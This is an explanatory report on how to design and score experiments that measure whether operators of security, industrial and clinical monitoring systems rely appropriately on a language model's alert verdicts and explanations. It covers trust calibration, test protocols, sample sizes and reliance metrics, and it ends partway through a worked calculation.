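# Measuring whether operators of AI-assisted monitoring systems trust the model appropriately

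## What it means for an operator to trust a monitoring model appropriately

A monitoring system collects readings or logs from a source such as a computer network, a chemical plant or a hospital patient, and raises an alert when the data look abnormal. An operator watches the alerts and makes the final decision on each one. In recent years, vendors have added a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text and writes ordinary prose) to assess each alert before it reaches the operator. The model returns a verdict, such as benign, uncertain or malicious, and writes an explanation. Some products also state how sure the model is. An operator trusts the model appropriately when they follow its correct verdicts and override its wrong ones because they can tell which are which.

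Such systems already exist. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent for security operations centres, where a team watches an organisation's computers for attacks. The agent investigates an alert in about 60 seconds on average, then shows the operator a true-positive or false-positive verdict, a confidence level, a summary of its reasoning and a timeline of the evidence. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* documents a similar product. For process control rooms, Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted an assistant that warned operators of alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead on average. Nuclear power is at an earlier stage. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, discuss a chat interface through which plant staff could ask about equipment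 health. A nurse using software that comments on a bedside monitor's alarm would be in the same position as these operators.

Published figures on these products mostly describe the model or the time it saves. Google compares its agent's verdicts with those of human experts on the same alerts and calls the result "verdict alignment". TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* points out that Google gave alert volumes and time savings but no false-positive rates. Even a full set of error rates would not show what an operator does after reading a wrong verdict.

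### The path of one alert

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of company-network logs that contained an attack, and had a language model investigate 1,247 of the resulting alerts. In one kind of alert from that set, a detection rule fires because a web server has rejected a run of malformed requests from a single address. The requests come from an attacker scanning the server for weaknesses. The same rule might also fire on the organisation's own security scanner. That alert would be a "benign trigger", meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate.

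Errors can occur before the model does anything. If log entries arrive late or never, every later step works from an incomplete record, which is why Google's agent waits five minutes by default before it starts. The detector can also miss the event. In *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a detection system on data from real industrial equipment. It found 83% of the abnormal samples in a water-treatment testbed but only 43% in a water-distribution testbed. When no alert appears, the operator has no verdict to follow or override, so a study of reliance will not count the missed event.

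Next the model gathers evidence. It might search for other activity from the suspicious address, but pick too narrow a time window and get nothing back. Tsegai and colleagues found that models often treat an empty result like this as a sign that the alert is harmless. With a method called ReAct, in which each search result guides the next search, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across all five methods in the study, dismissals after empty searches were right 937 times and wrong 211 times. An operator who accepted these dismissals because they are usually right would still let through about one real attack for every five or six alerts closed this way.

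A model's verdicts can also get worse when it reviews them. One method, which had the model reconsider its decisions, corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong. Another, which had it write and answer checking questions, corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. An on-screen message that the model has double-checked its work is therefore a poor reason to trust the verdict.

All five methods dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. That rate is specific to the test, which used a single attack scenario and GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Two kinds of scanning accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The same researchers cut the rate to 3.1% with the same model by having separate agents challenge and judge each proposed verdict. Errors will probably keep entering at the same points even as the rates change.

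After the model gives its verdict, its explanation or any uncertainty it states can mislead the operator, who may also misread the screen or never open the log. An escalated alert goes to another analyst, who can correct a mistake, but a closed alert may get no further review. If the operator accepts a wrong "benign" verdict and closes the alert, the records may not show the mistake.

### Trust, reliance and override

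In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people work with automation and named three ways it goes wrong. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation, which they said false alarms commonly cause. Designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, the share of all monitored cases in which the event is real. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work alongside it.

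Seven years later, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* asked how trust affects people's reliance on automation. Their examples include both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers could have brought.

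For measurement, Lee and See's most useful contribution was to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that the model will help the operator reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. An operator who thinks "this model is good on web scans" trusts it, whatever they do next. The operator relies on the model when it returns "benign" and they close the web-server alert. If the operator escalates the alert despite that verdict, they are overriding the model.

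When a real attack triggers an alert but the model judges it benign, an operator who closes the alert has adopted a wrong verdict, which is overreliance. An operator who overrides the verdict is correct. If the model instead returns "malicious" and the operator closes the alert as another false alarm, that is underreliance. An "uncertain" verdict fits none of these terms because it contains no judgment to adopt or reject, so evaluators have to decide beforehand how to count it.

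Appropriate reliance can be judged only from an operator's decisions over many alerts, including some the model classified correctly and some it got wrong. An operator who escalates every web-server alert out of habit will be right to override the model when it wrongly labels one benign, even without noticing the error. That single decision can't distinguish this operator from one who saw the problem.

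Papers define reliance differently. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines it as practical dependence that rests on consistent performance and verifiable outputs, which excludes dependence on poor grounds. A neutral definition works better for measurement because operators do adopt verdicts on poor grounds, and a measure of reliance should count those cases too.

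### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches what the model can do. Lee and See use *overtrust* for trust that exceeds the system's capability and *distrust* for trust that falls short of it. In the example, the model misses four in ten web scans, so an operator who believes it almost never misses one overtrusts it.

Trust that is calibrated on average is not enough for an operator to catch a model's errors. Suppose a model is right on 95 of every 100 alerts and the operator believes exactly that, so their overall trust is perfectly calibrated. If they accept all 100 verdicts, they catch none of the five errors. If they reject five verdicts at random, they can expect to catch 0.25 errors and throw out 4.75 correct verdicts. More suspicion makes things worse here because most of the verdicts the operator rejects are correct.

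This operator lacks *resolution*, Lee and See's term for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They also describe two forms of *specificity*. With high functional specificity, the operator's trust differs between parts of the system or kinds of task. They might trust the model on phishing emails but doubt it on web scans. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes as they happen, so it drops for the hour a log source is offline and recovers afterwards.

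These ideas need some adjustment when a model gives verdicts on alerts. Lee and See described reliance as engaging or disengaging the automation, as a pilot does with an autopilot, though they called this a simplification. An operator using a triage model must decide whether to rely on it for each alert, perhaps hundreds of times in a shift, so resolution and specificity matter more than the overall level of trust.

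### Why high trust can go with poor reliance, and low trust with good

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. They borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

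An operator may think highly of the model and still decide without it. Google's agent can run for up to 20 minutes on a single alert, and an operator with a full queue may have closed the alert by then. Another operator might think the model is mediocre but adopt its verdicts anyway, because agreeing takes one click and checking takes ten minutes. An operator with low trust can also rely on the model appropriately, if they respond to their doubts by checking the raw logs and base their decision on what they find.

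There is some evidence that more trusting people can be better monitors. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that compared people with high and low scores on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but they leave this for further study. Although the result comes from one condition of one experiment, it is enough to warn against using a trust questionnaire as a substitute for counting operators' decisions.

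### What a language model changes

Lee and See list three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A bare alarm gives an operator little beyond its track record. A language model adds a paragraph to every alert that looks like information about process. Lee and See say that operators tend to trust automation when they can understand how it works and it seems capable of handling the situation, but the model's paragraph may not describe how the model works.

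*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), a study of software for analysing student data, notes that a language model will produce "a fluent narration whether or not it is true". An operator who has learned to spot a colleague's shaky reasoning from a hesitant report therefore cannot judge the model's reasoning by its style.

Researchers disagree about how informative a model's explanations of its own answers are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, so a self-explanation is just another output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends self-explanations using a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. If the explanation is faithful,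 it should improve the predictions, and the paper concludes that self-explanations do. Both positions could be right, since an explanation can carry information about a model's tendencies without describing how the model reached a particular verdict. Such an explanation can help an operator predict how the model will handle similar alerts, but it does not settle whether the model was right to dismiss the current one.

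The explanation may also come from a different model than the detection. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (Balasubramanian et al., 2025) describes a log-monitoring chatbot in which a small classifier, RoBERTa, flags abnormal entries and GPT-4o turns the result into a readable reply. In the water-plant system of Woo and colleagues, the language model's role varies from case to case. When the statistical detector reaches a firm decision, the language model explains it without altering it. In one attack, someone forced an inlet valve open until a tank overflowed, and the explanation named that valve and a pump as the main suspects. When the detector finds the case ambiguous, the language model makes the decision itself. Unless the display shows which model made the decision, an operator could read two similar explanations and not know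 that one reports the detector's decision and the other the language model's own.

The model that explains a label can be less accurate than the model that assigned it. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026) describes a language model that explains and validates the labels of a separate detection pipeline. The language model reached 91% precision in validating those labels, but the pipeline classified anomalies more accurately. An operator who gives the language model's approval more weight than the pipeline's label is therefore putting more trust in the less accurate classifier. An evaluator who asks operators whether they "trust the AI" in such a system will not know which component their answers refer to.

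### Clear, faithful and checkable explanations

An explanation is clear if the operator can understand it in the time available. It is faithful, as Afroogh and colleagues use the word, if it accurately represents what the model computed. It is checkable if it points to evidence the operator can compare with the source.

The explanation "No other activity from this address; probably a faulty browser; benign" is clear. It may well be faithful too, if the verdict did depend on the search finding nothing, but the verdict is still wrong. The operator could check the explanation if it also stated which logs the model searched and over what period, because they could then search a longer period and find the scan. An explanation can also be checkable without being faithful, for example when every log line it quotes is genuine but the verdict depended on something else.

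*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) shows how a designer can pursue both properties. The model assigns a label in a first pass. In a second pass, with a different prompt, it may not change that label and must copy its evidence word for word from the input, so a reader can look it up. To test faithfulness, the researchers rerun the classifier on the cited evidence alone, then on the input without that evidence. If the label stays the same in the first run and changes in the second, the evidence did bear on the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* objects to such tests for self-explanations, because a language model's output can vary between identical runs and can change when even a comma is removed. Repeating each run many times would address the variation between identical runs, but not the sensitivity to small changes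 in the input.

For the decision on a single alert, checkability probably matters most, since it lets the operator verify the alert without relying on the model. Faithfulness is more useful to the engineers who maintain the system, and to operators who want to learn over months where it tends to fail. Checking takes time and can also reduce trust. Yamani and colleagues observe that operators who do not recognise a chatbot's errors may draw wrong conclusions, while those who do may trust it less afterwards. If trust scores fall after a plant introduces checkable explanations, the operators may simply have started to find the model's mistakes.

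## Designing a test of operators' reliance

In a test of reliance, operators work through alerts whose true answers the evaluator knows, and the evaluator compares the operators' decisions with the model's verdicts. The result depends on which alerts the evaluator picks, who takes part, and whether operators form their own view before they see the model's.

### The decision and its true answer

The evaluator should score the decision that has consequences, not the operator's opinion of the verdict. For the web-server alert, that decision is whether to close or escalate it. A "benign" verdict implies closing the alert, and a "malicious" one implies escalating it. The evaluator should count alerts with an "uncertain" verdict separately.

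The answer form for an alert test should start with nothing selected, because default answers affect the score. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each, with help from an image-reading model. For every finding, they estimated a likelihood, marked it present or absent, and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The form started at "0%" and "no", so a finding that a radiologist never considered was recorded as judged absent. Only about 7% of the findings were present, which helps explain why the radiologists agreed with the model about 90% of the time regardless of how they worked.

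Operators also need the evidence they would have at work. In Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, the model starts from one alert and searches a live log database, whereas an earlier benchmark paired each alert with a selected file of network traffic. An evaluator who gives operators only the file containing the attack does part of the investigation for them. But operators still need logs, because without them they have no sound basis for overriding the model.

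The correct answers in a test are sometimes easy to establish. If the alerts come from a staged attack, the people who staged it know which ones are real. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 online participants predict from student records who would graduate, and the university's data showed who did. But a participant who reads the evidence correctly can still be scored as wrong, because a student with excellent marks may drop out for reasons that appear nowhere in the record. A panel of experts with plenty of time can check beforehand that the evidence in each alert is enough to reach the true answer.

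When only expert judgment is available, experts will disagree. Between 10 and 13 radiologists had labelled each image that Fogliato and colleagues used, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them saw it. Their agreement was weak, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), partly because the researchers had deliberately picked contested images. With labels like these, some of the model's "errors" match the opinion of a minority of experts, so accepting one isn't clearly overreliance. The researchers therefore ran a separate analysis of the findings on which they expected the least disagreement. An evaluator of alerts can do the same, using experts who label independently and without seeing the model's output. Dropping the contested alerts altogether would make the test easier than the operators' actual work.

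### The comparison arms

A full test has four conditions: no model, verdict only, verdict with explanation, and verdict with stated uncertainty. All four should use the same alerts, and the three with a model should show the same verdicts.

A test arm in which operators work without the model shows which mistakes they would have made anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, defines overreliance as the share of answers that were wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. People who saw no suggestion also got some of these questions wrong, though significantly fewer. If operators with a model close 50% of the real attacks it has labelled benign, and operators without the model close 30% of the same alerts, the model accounts for about 20 of the 50 percentage points.

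The verdict-only arm is the right baseline for measuring the effect of showing operators explanations or uncertainty. If an evaluator instead compares operators who see a verdict and an explanation with operators who have no model, any difference could come from the verdict alone.

Some displays show a verdict and a confidence score together, and Fogliato and colleagues found a way to separate their effects without adding another study arm. Their display flagged a finding once the model's confidence reached 60%, so findings just below and just above that threshold have similar evidence but different verdicts. Radiologists who saw the model's output from the start identified 20% of the findings with confidence from 55% to 59%, and 48% of those from 60% to 65%. Such a large jump over a small change in confidence suggests that they were responding to the flag. The method applies only to borderline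 cases and needs many of them.

### Answering before or after seeing the verdict

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, distinguish two protocols. In the sequential protocol, the operator answers alone, then sees the model's advice and may revise the answer. In the concurrent protocol, the advice is on the screen from the start, as it is for most operators at work. Researchers mostly use the sequential protocol. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, most of them with novices.

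The sequential protocol is popular because agreement with the model is ambiguous without a first answer. An operator who closes an alert after a "benign" verdict may have followed the model or reached the same conclusion alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) lists the eight possible combinations of right and wrong for the first answer, the advice and the final answer. When the first answer and the advice differ, the final answer shows whether the person switched. Two common measures use only those cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the model's answer when their first answer was wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the model was wrong. Researchers can also use the first answer to calculate how well an ideal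 combination of the person's and the model's information would perform, a benchmark that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends.

A concurrent test can recover some of this information if it includes a condition without the model. Let θ be the probability that an operator would be right unaided, and β the probability that they adopt the verdict when they would have disagreed with it. In the model that Tejeda and colleagues propose, reduced here to a choice between closing and escalating, the chance of a right decision is

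- θ + (1 − θ)β when the verdict is right
- θ(1 − β) when the verdict is wrong.

Suppose operators are right on 60% of alerts unaided, 84% when the model's verdict is right, and 42% when it is wrong. Then β is 0.6 for right verdicts and 0.3 for wrong ones. Operators adopt right verdicts twice as often as wrong ones, so they can tell the two apart to some degree.

Operators differ in skill and alerts differ in difficulty, so Tejeda and colleagues estimate θ for each pairing of person and item, with log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s·a − d. Here a is the person's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and s is how sharply the item separates able people from less able ones. Their participants classified noisy images, and each image appeared both with and without assistance so that the researchers could estimate its difficulty. The reliance they inferred closely tracked the reliance they observed directly in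 a separate sequential experiment. The method assumes that people form the same private judgment when the advice is already visible as they would without it, which is false for an operator who stops reading the logs on seeing "benign".

In the sequential protocol, answering before seeing the model's advice can change how people respond to that advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists the protocol among four "cognitive forcing" designs, which researchers use to make people think before they accept advice. An evaluator who uses it may therefore reduce the overreliance they are trying to measure.

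The size and even the direction of the effect vary between studies. The radiologists who answered first went on to identify 65% of the findings that the model flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags at once, and revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the model disagreed. Spillner and colleagues found the reverse with online participants. Those who answered first changed their minds in about 35% of disagreements, and their odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times those of people who saw the prediction immediately. The results may differ because radiologists hold firmer opinions about X-rays than members of the public do about Portuguese students, but this is only a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways.

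In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had participants judge whether two photographs showed the same person, then showed them the model's advice only if they had disagreed with it. Participants followed correct advice less often than when it was visible from the start. That comparison left out cases in which participants had already agreed with the model and so never saw its advice. When the researchers included those cases, agreement was higher than when the advice was visible from the start.

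An operator's first answer to an alert, given before seeing the model's suggestion, may also partly reflect the model's suggestions on earlier alerts. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients before and after seeing a model's suggestion, and noticed that repeated suggestions could influence later "unaided" answers. Starting with a block of alerts without the model, or using a separate group that never sees its suggestions, gives a cleaner baseline.

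For most evaluations, the best plan is probably to run the main comparison in the workflow operators will actually use, usually a concurrent one, and to add a condition without the model. Evaluators can then measure RAIR and RSR in a smaller sequential group. Spillner and colleagues also advise testing in the intended workflow. In their study, explanations were associated with higher reported trust among people who answered first and slightly lower trust among those who did not, so a finding about explanations under one protocol may not hold under the other.

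### How many verdicts should be wrong

A realistic sample of alerts would be useless for a short test. Tsegai and colleagues write that security analysts handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises. Twenty alerts drawn at random would almost certainly include no attack for the model to miss. The model's errors can also be too rare to study. In the face-matching experiments, the model was right 92.5% of the time and made three errors in each block of 40. Kokje and colleagues suspected that they had too few errors to detect differences.

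Evaluators therefore add errors, sometimes many. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined overreliance on 122 questions for which the model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. The paper reports people's accuracy separately for the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong, which is sensible because a combined score would depend heavily on the proportion of each.

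Separate reporting doesn't solve the whole problem, because people respond to the error rate. Kokje and colleagues cite one experiment in which people adjusted their reliance to a system's accuracy without being told what it was, and another in which they adjusted to a stated accuracy while the real one stayed the same. If the model is wrong on a third of the alerts in a test, operators will probably be warier than they are at work. Suppose they accept 40% of the wrong verdicts in the test. If the model is wrong on 5% of alerts at work, the test predicts two accepted errors per 100 alerts. But if operators relax when errors are rare and accept 70% of them, the true figure is 3.5, and reweighting the test data would not reveal it.

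Two precautions are to run the test at two error rates, such as 10% and 30%, to see how much acceptance changes, and to open with a long run of mostly correct verdicts. The share of alerts that are real attacks also matters. When von Felten and colleagues used a model trained on too many dengue cases, participants became worse at judging when to rely on it. A test in which half the alerts are real attacks could similarly distort operators' sense of how reliable a "malicious" verdict is.

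Wrong verdicts should include both missed attacks and false alarms, preferably errors the model has really made. Spillner and colleagues chose their model's errors at random, and they acknowledge that its explanations therefore couldn't help anyone spot a systematic weakness. A triage model that dismisses attacks when a search returns nothing has such a weakness, and an attentive operator could learn to recognise it.

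If a model's stated confidence is informative, most of its wrong verdicts come with low confidence, so an operator who rejects them may have read the logs or may only have followed the score. To find out which, some evaluators decouple confidence from correctness. With 14 right and 6 wrong verdicts, they would show high confidence on seven of the right ones and three of the wrong ones, and low confidence on the rest. Verdicts are then right 70% of the time at either level, and any difference in acceptance between the levels comes from the displayed confidence. But operators may discover that the score is uninformative and start to ignore it, so a decoupled test can't measure how much a useful score would help. Measuring that requires a second set of alerts with the model's real scores.

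### Operators, stakes and feedback

Novices are plentiful and cheap to recruit, but their results can be misleading about experts. In *AI Knows Best?*, online participants answered 75.5% of questions incorrectly when shown a wrong AI label, compared with 66.0% for working tutors. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting, the two groups did not differ significantly. A study with novices alone could therefore misjudge both how much operators overrely on the AI and which display suits them.

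Real operators are hard to recruit. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a planned trial with 25 cybersecurity students and 15 practitioners that would include high alert volume and fatigue, but the trial was postponed for lack of resources and ethics approval. Experience within the profession may also matter. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that security practitioners ranked overreliance above hallucination as a concern, and it proposes comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure. Students are useful for finding faults in the test, but for the main result, a few dozen operators from the relevant kind of team are probably more useful than several hundred people without that background.

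The test should put operators under the same time pressure as the job, because an operator with ten spare minutes can check a verdict they would accept unchecked on a busy night. The evaluator can present alerts as a growing queue and record how long the operator spends on each alert and which logs they open. Fogliato and colleagues also used two questions from the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire to ask about mental demand and frustration.

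How participants are paid influences their effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that the usual incentive schemes encourage overreliance, and an alternative scheme reduced it in an experiment with 180 people. Spillner and colleagues paid everyone a flat £3 for an imaginary task, while Kokje and colleagues offered a bonus to the top 10% of performers. In a test that uses alerts, a bonus that shrinks more for a missed attack than for a false alarm would reflect the stakes of the job better than one based on the number of correct answers.

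Practice alerts and a short comprehension quiz keep confusion about the interface from looking like distrust of the model. Whether to give participants feedback is harder to decide. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants learned after each decision whether it was correct and then rated their trust from 0 to 10, so that the researchers could follow trust as it changed. Spillner and colleagues withheld feedback because it could affect trust. Operators who close an alert at work often never find out whether they were right, so a test without feedback is usually more realistic, but a test of how operators learn over time would need feedback.

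### What a trust questionnaire adds

One validated scale is the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, which Madsen and Gregor published in 2000. Users rate their agreement with statements about the system's reliability (for instance, that it analyses problems consistently), its technical competence (that its advice is as good as a highly competent person's) and how understandable it is. Other statements cover faith, such as believing the system over oneself when unsure, and personal attachment. Spillner and colleagues left out the parts on understandability and attachment, along with three other items that did not fit their task. Evaluators often have to make such cuts, but a shortened scale may not be as valid as the original.

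In that study, trust scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often people agreed with the model, so they accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Reviews cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) warn against using reported trust as a stand-in for changed decisions. In one of the six studies examined closely in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), trust ratings fell after the AI made errors, but reliance fell less.

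Questionnaires are still worth the few minutes they take, because they can reveal distrust that operators' decisions alone would not. An operator may agree with the model on nearly every alert because the alerts are easy for both, yet consider the model untrustworthy and stop using it once the trial ends. Asking after the last alert is safest, since repeated questions about trust may make operators suspicious.

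### How many operators and how many alerts

Suppose each operator sees 20 alerts, the model is wrong on 6, and operators are right unaided 60% of the time. RSR uses only the alerts on which the operator's initial judgment was right and the model was wrong, so each person supplies 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 cases on average. Even if all the alerts are equally hard, about 18% of operators will have two or fewer cases. RAIR has slightly more data, with an average of 14 × 0.4 = 5.6 cases per person.

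If the true RSR is 70%, the standard error for one operator is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 3.6) = 0.24. The 95% margin is 47 percentage points either way, giving an interval that extends past 100%, so the score is too imprecise to judge an individual operator.

Thirty operators supply 108 cases, but the cases aren't independent. Some operators are more stubborn than others, and all the cases come from the same six alerts. If one of those alerts contains an obvious clue, almost everyone will catch the error. The standard error of √(0.21 / 108) = 0.044 and the resulting margin of 9 points would be correct only if the cases were independent.

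Alerts can matter more than people. In the first face-matching experiment of Kokje and colleagues, differences between face pairs accounted for about 32% of the variance in whether answers were correct (on the log-odds scale), and differences between participants for about 11%. As a milder assumption, let alerts account for 20% of the variance of 0.21, operators for 10% and chance for the remaining 70%. The squared standard error is then

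0.021 / operators + 0.042 / wrong alerts + 0.147 / cases.

For 30 operators and six wrong alerts, the margin grows from 9 points to 19.

| Design | Cases for RSR | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 operators, same 6 wrong verdicts, treated as independent | 108 | ±9 |
| 30 operators, same 6 wrong verdicts, nested | 108 | ±19 |
| 60 operators, same 6 wrong verdicts, nested | 216 | ±18 |
| 30 operators, same 12 wrong verdicts among 40 alerts, nested | 216 | ±14 |
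| 30 operators, 6 wrong verdicts each from a pool of 60, nested | 108 | ±10 |

Doubling the number of operators helps little, because the test still uses only six alerts. Giving each operator a different selection from a large pool of alerts helps most and takes no more of anyone's time. With only six alerts, even the margin of 19 is somewhat too narrow.

Comparing two displays is easier in one respect, because the difficulty of each alert cancels out if both groups see the same alerts and the display has the same effect on all of them. Even so, under these assumptions an evaluator would need about 97 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in RSR, and few organisations have that many. A practical alternative is for every operator to use every display, with different alerts on each. Kokje and colleagues did this with several versions of each experiment,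 so that each face pair appeared in every condition. However, habits formed with one display may persist into the next.

The analysis should reflect the same structure. For each usable case, a mixed-effects logistic model takes the form

log-odds of keeping the right answer = b₀ + b₁ × display + operator + alert,

where the last two terms let each operator and each alert have its own starting level. Spillner and colleagues used a model of this kind. Fogliato and colleagues instead estimated their error bars by repeatedly resampling the radiologists. Those error bars allow for a different group of radiologists but not for a different set of X-rays.

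### A checklist for preregistration

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting data, so that readers can tell planned analyses from later ideas. Plans can change if the researchers admit it. Von Felten and colleagues, for example, disclosed that they had added the order of the cases to their analysis after registering. A plan for a reliance test should cover these points:

- the decision to score, and the action that each verdict implies, including "uncertain"
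- who sets the true answers, whether they work without seeing the verdicts, and what happens to alerts on which they disagree
- the arms, the protocol (sequential or concurrent) and the one comparison that matters most
- the number of wrong verdicts in each direction, where they come from, and what operators hear about the model's accuracy
- how stated confidence relates to correctness in the test set
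- who may take part, and the rules for practice, time limits, pay and feedback
- the grounds for excluding someone, such as failed attention checks or implausibly fast answers
- the trust questionnaire, any items left out, and when operators complete it
- the smallest difference worth detecting, and the calculation behind the numbers of operators and alerts
- the statistical model, with terms for operators and alerts, and the treatment of operators who supply no usable cases

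## Calculating overreliance, underreliance and discrimination from operators' decisions

A sequential test gives the evaluator four facts about every decision: the operator's first answer, the model's verdict, the operator's final answer and the truth. Most measures of reliance are fractions built from counts of these facts. They differ mainly in which decisions go into the denominator, so the same decisions can yield an "overreliance" of 28%, 67% or 80%.

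The calculations all use one set of invented results. Ten operators each judge 20 alerts, choosing either to close or to escalate each one. The model is right on 140 of the 200 decisions. On these, the operators' first answers are right 90 times and wrong 50 times, and they switch to the model's answer in 30 of the 50. On the 60 decisions where the model is wrong, the operators' first answers are right 36 times, but they switch to the model's wrong answer in 24 of the 36. In the other 24 of the 60, their first answer is the same wrong answer as the model's. Operators never change an answer that matches the model's.

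The operators' first answers are therefore right 126 times out of 200 (63%) and their final answers 132 times (66%). The model alone is right 70% of the time, so the operators improved with its help but would have done better by accepting every verdict. These totals don't show whether they relied on the model too much or too little.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies in their review by how they classify such outcomes. Ten take the traditional view, which compares only the model's verdict with the operator's final answer. Adopting a wrong verdict is then overreliance, regardless of the operator's first answer. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which counts only decisions where the operator's first answer differs from the model's verdict. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed this view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). The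 last two take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, and classify outcomes by whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

| First answer | Verdict | Final answer | Decisions | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 90 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | underreliance | not counted | detrimental underreliance |
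| wrong | right | right | 30 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial overreliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 20 | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 12 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 24 | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental overreliance |
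| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial underreliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 24 | overreliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

The example contains 48 cases of overreliance on the traditional view but 24 on the appropriateness view, which excludes the 24 where operators had already made the same mistake before seeing the model's verdict. The dominance view covers all eight rows, but its labels are awkward. For example, an operator who replaces a wrong answer with the model's correct verdict shows "beneficial overreliance", a contradiction in ordinary usage.

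The most common measure in the review was final accuracy, which 16 studies reported. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Eight reported how often people agreed with the model, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. One study also recorded whether the explanation was right separately from whether the verdict was, which is useful because a language model can give bad reasons for a correct verdict. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so research on reliance as a whole is probably less careful than these counts suggest.

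### Agreement and switching

The two simplest measures ignore the truth altogether:

- agreement fraction = final answers that match the verdict / all decisions = 168 / 200 = 0.84
- switch fraction = switches to the verdict / initial disagreements = 54 / 86 = 0.63

The agreement fraction of 84% overstates how much the operators relied on the model, because their first answers, given before they saw the verdict, already matched it in 114 of the 200 decisions (57%). If the alerts had been easier, both the operators and the model would have been right more often, and agreement would have risen without anyone relying on the model more.

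The switch fraction removes this overlap because it covers only the decisions on which the operator and the model disagreed. However, it counts switches to right and wrong verdicts equally. If 42 of the operators' 54 switches had been to right verdicts, rather than 30, both fractions would be unchanged, but final accuracy would be 78% instead of 66%.

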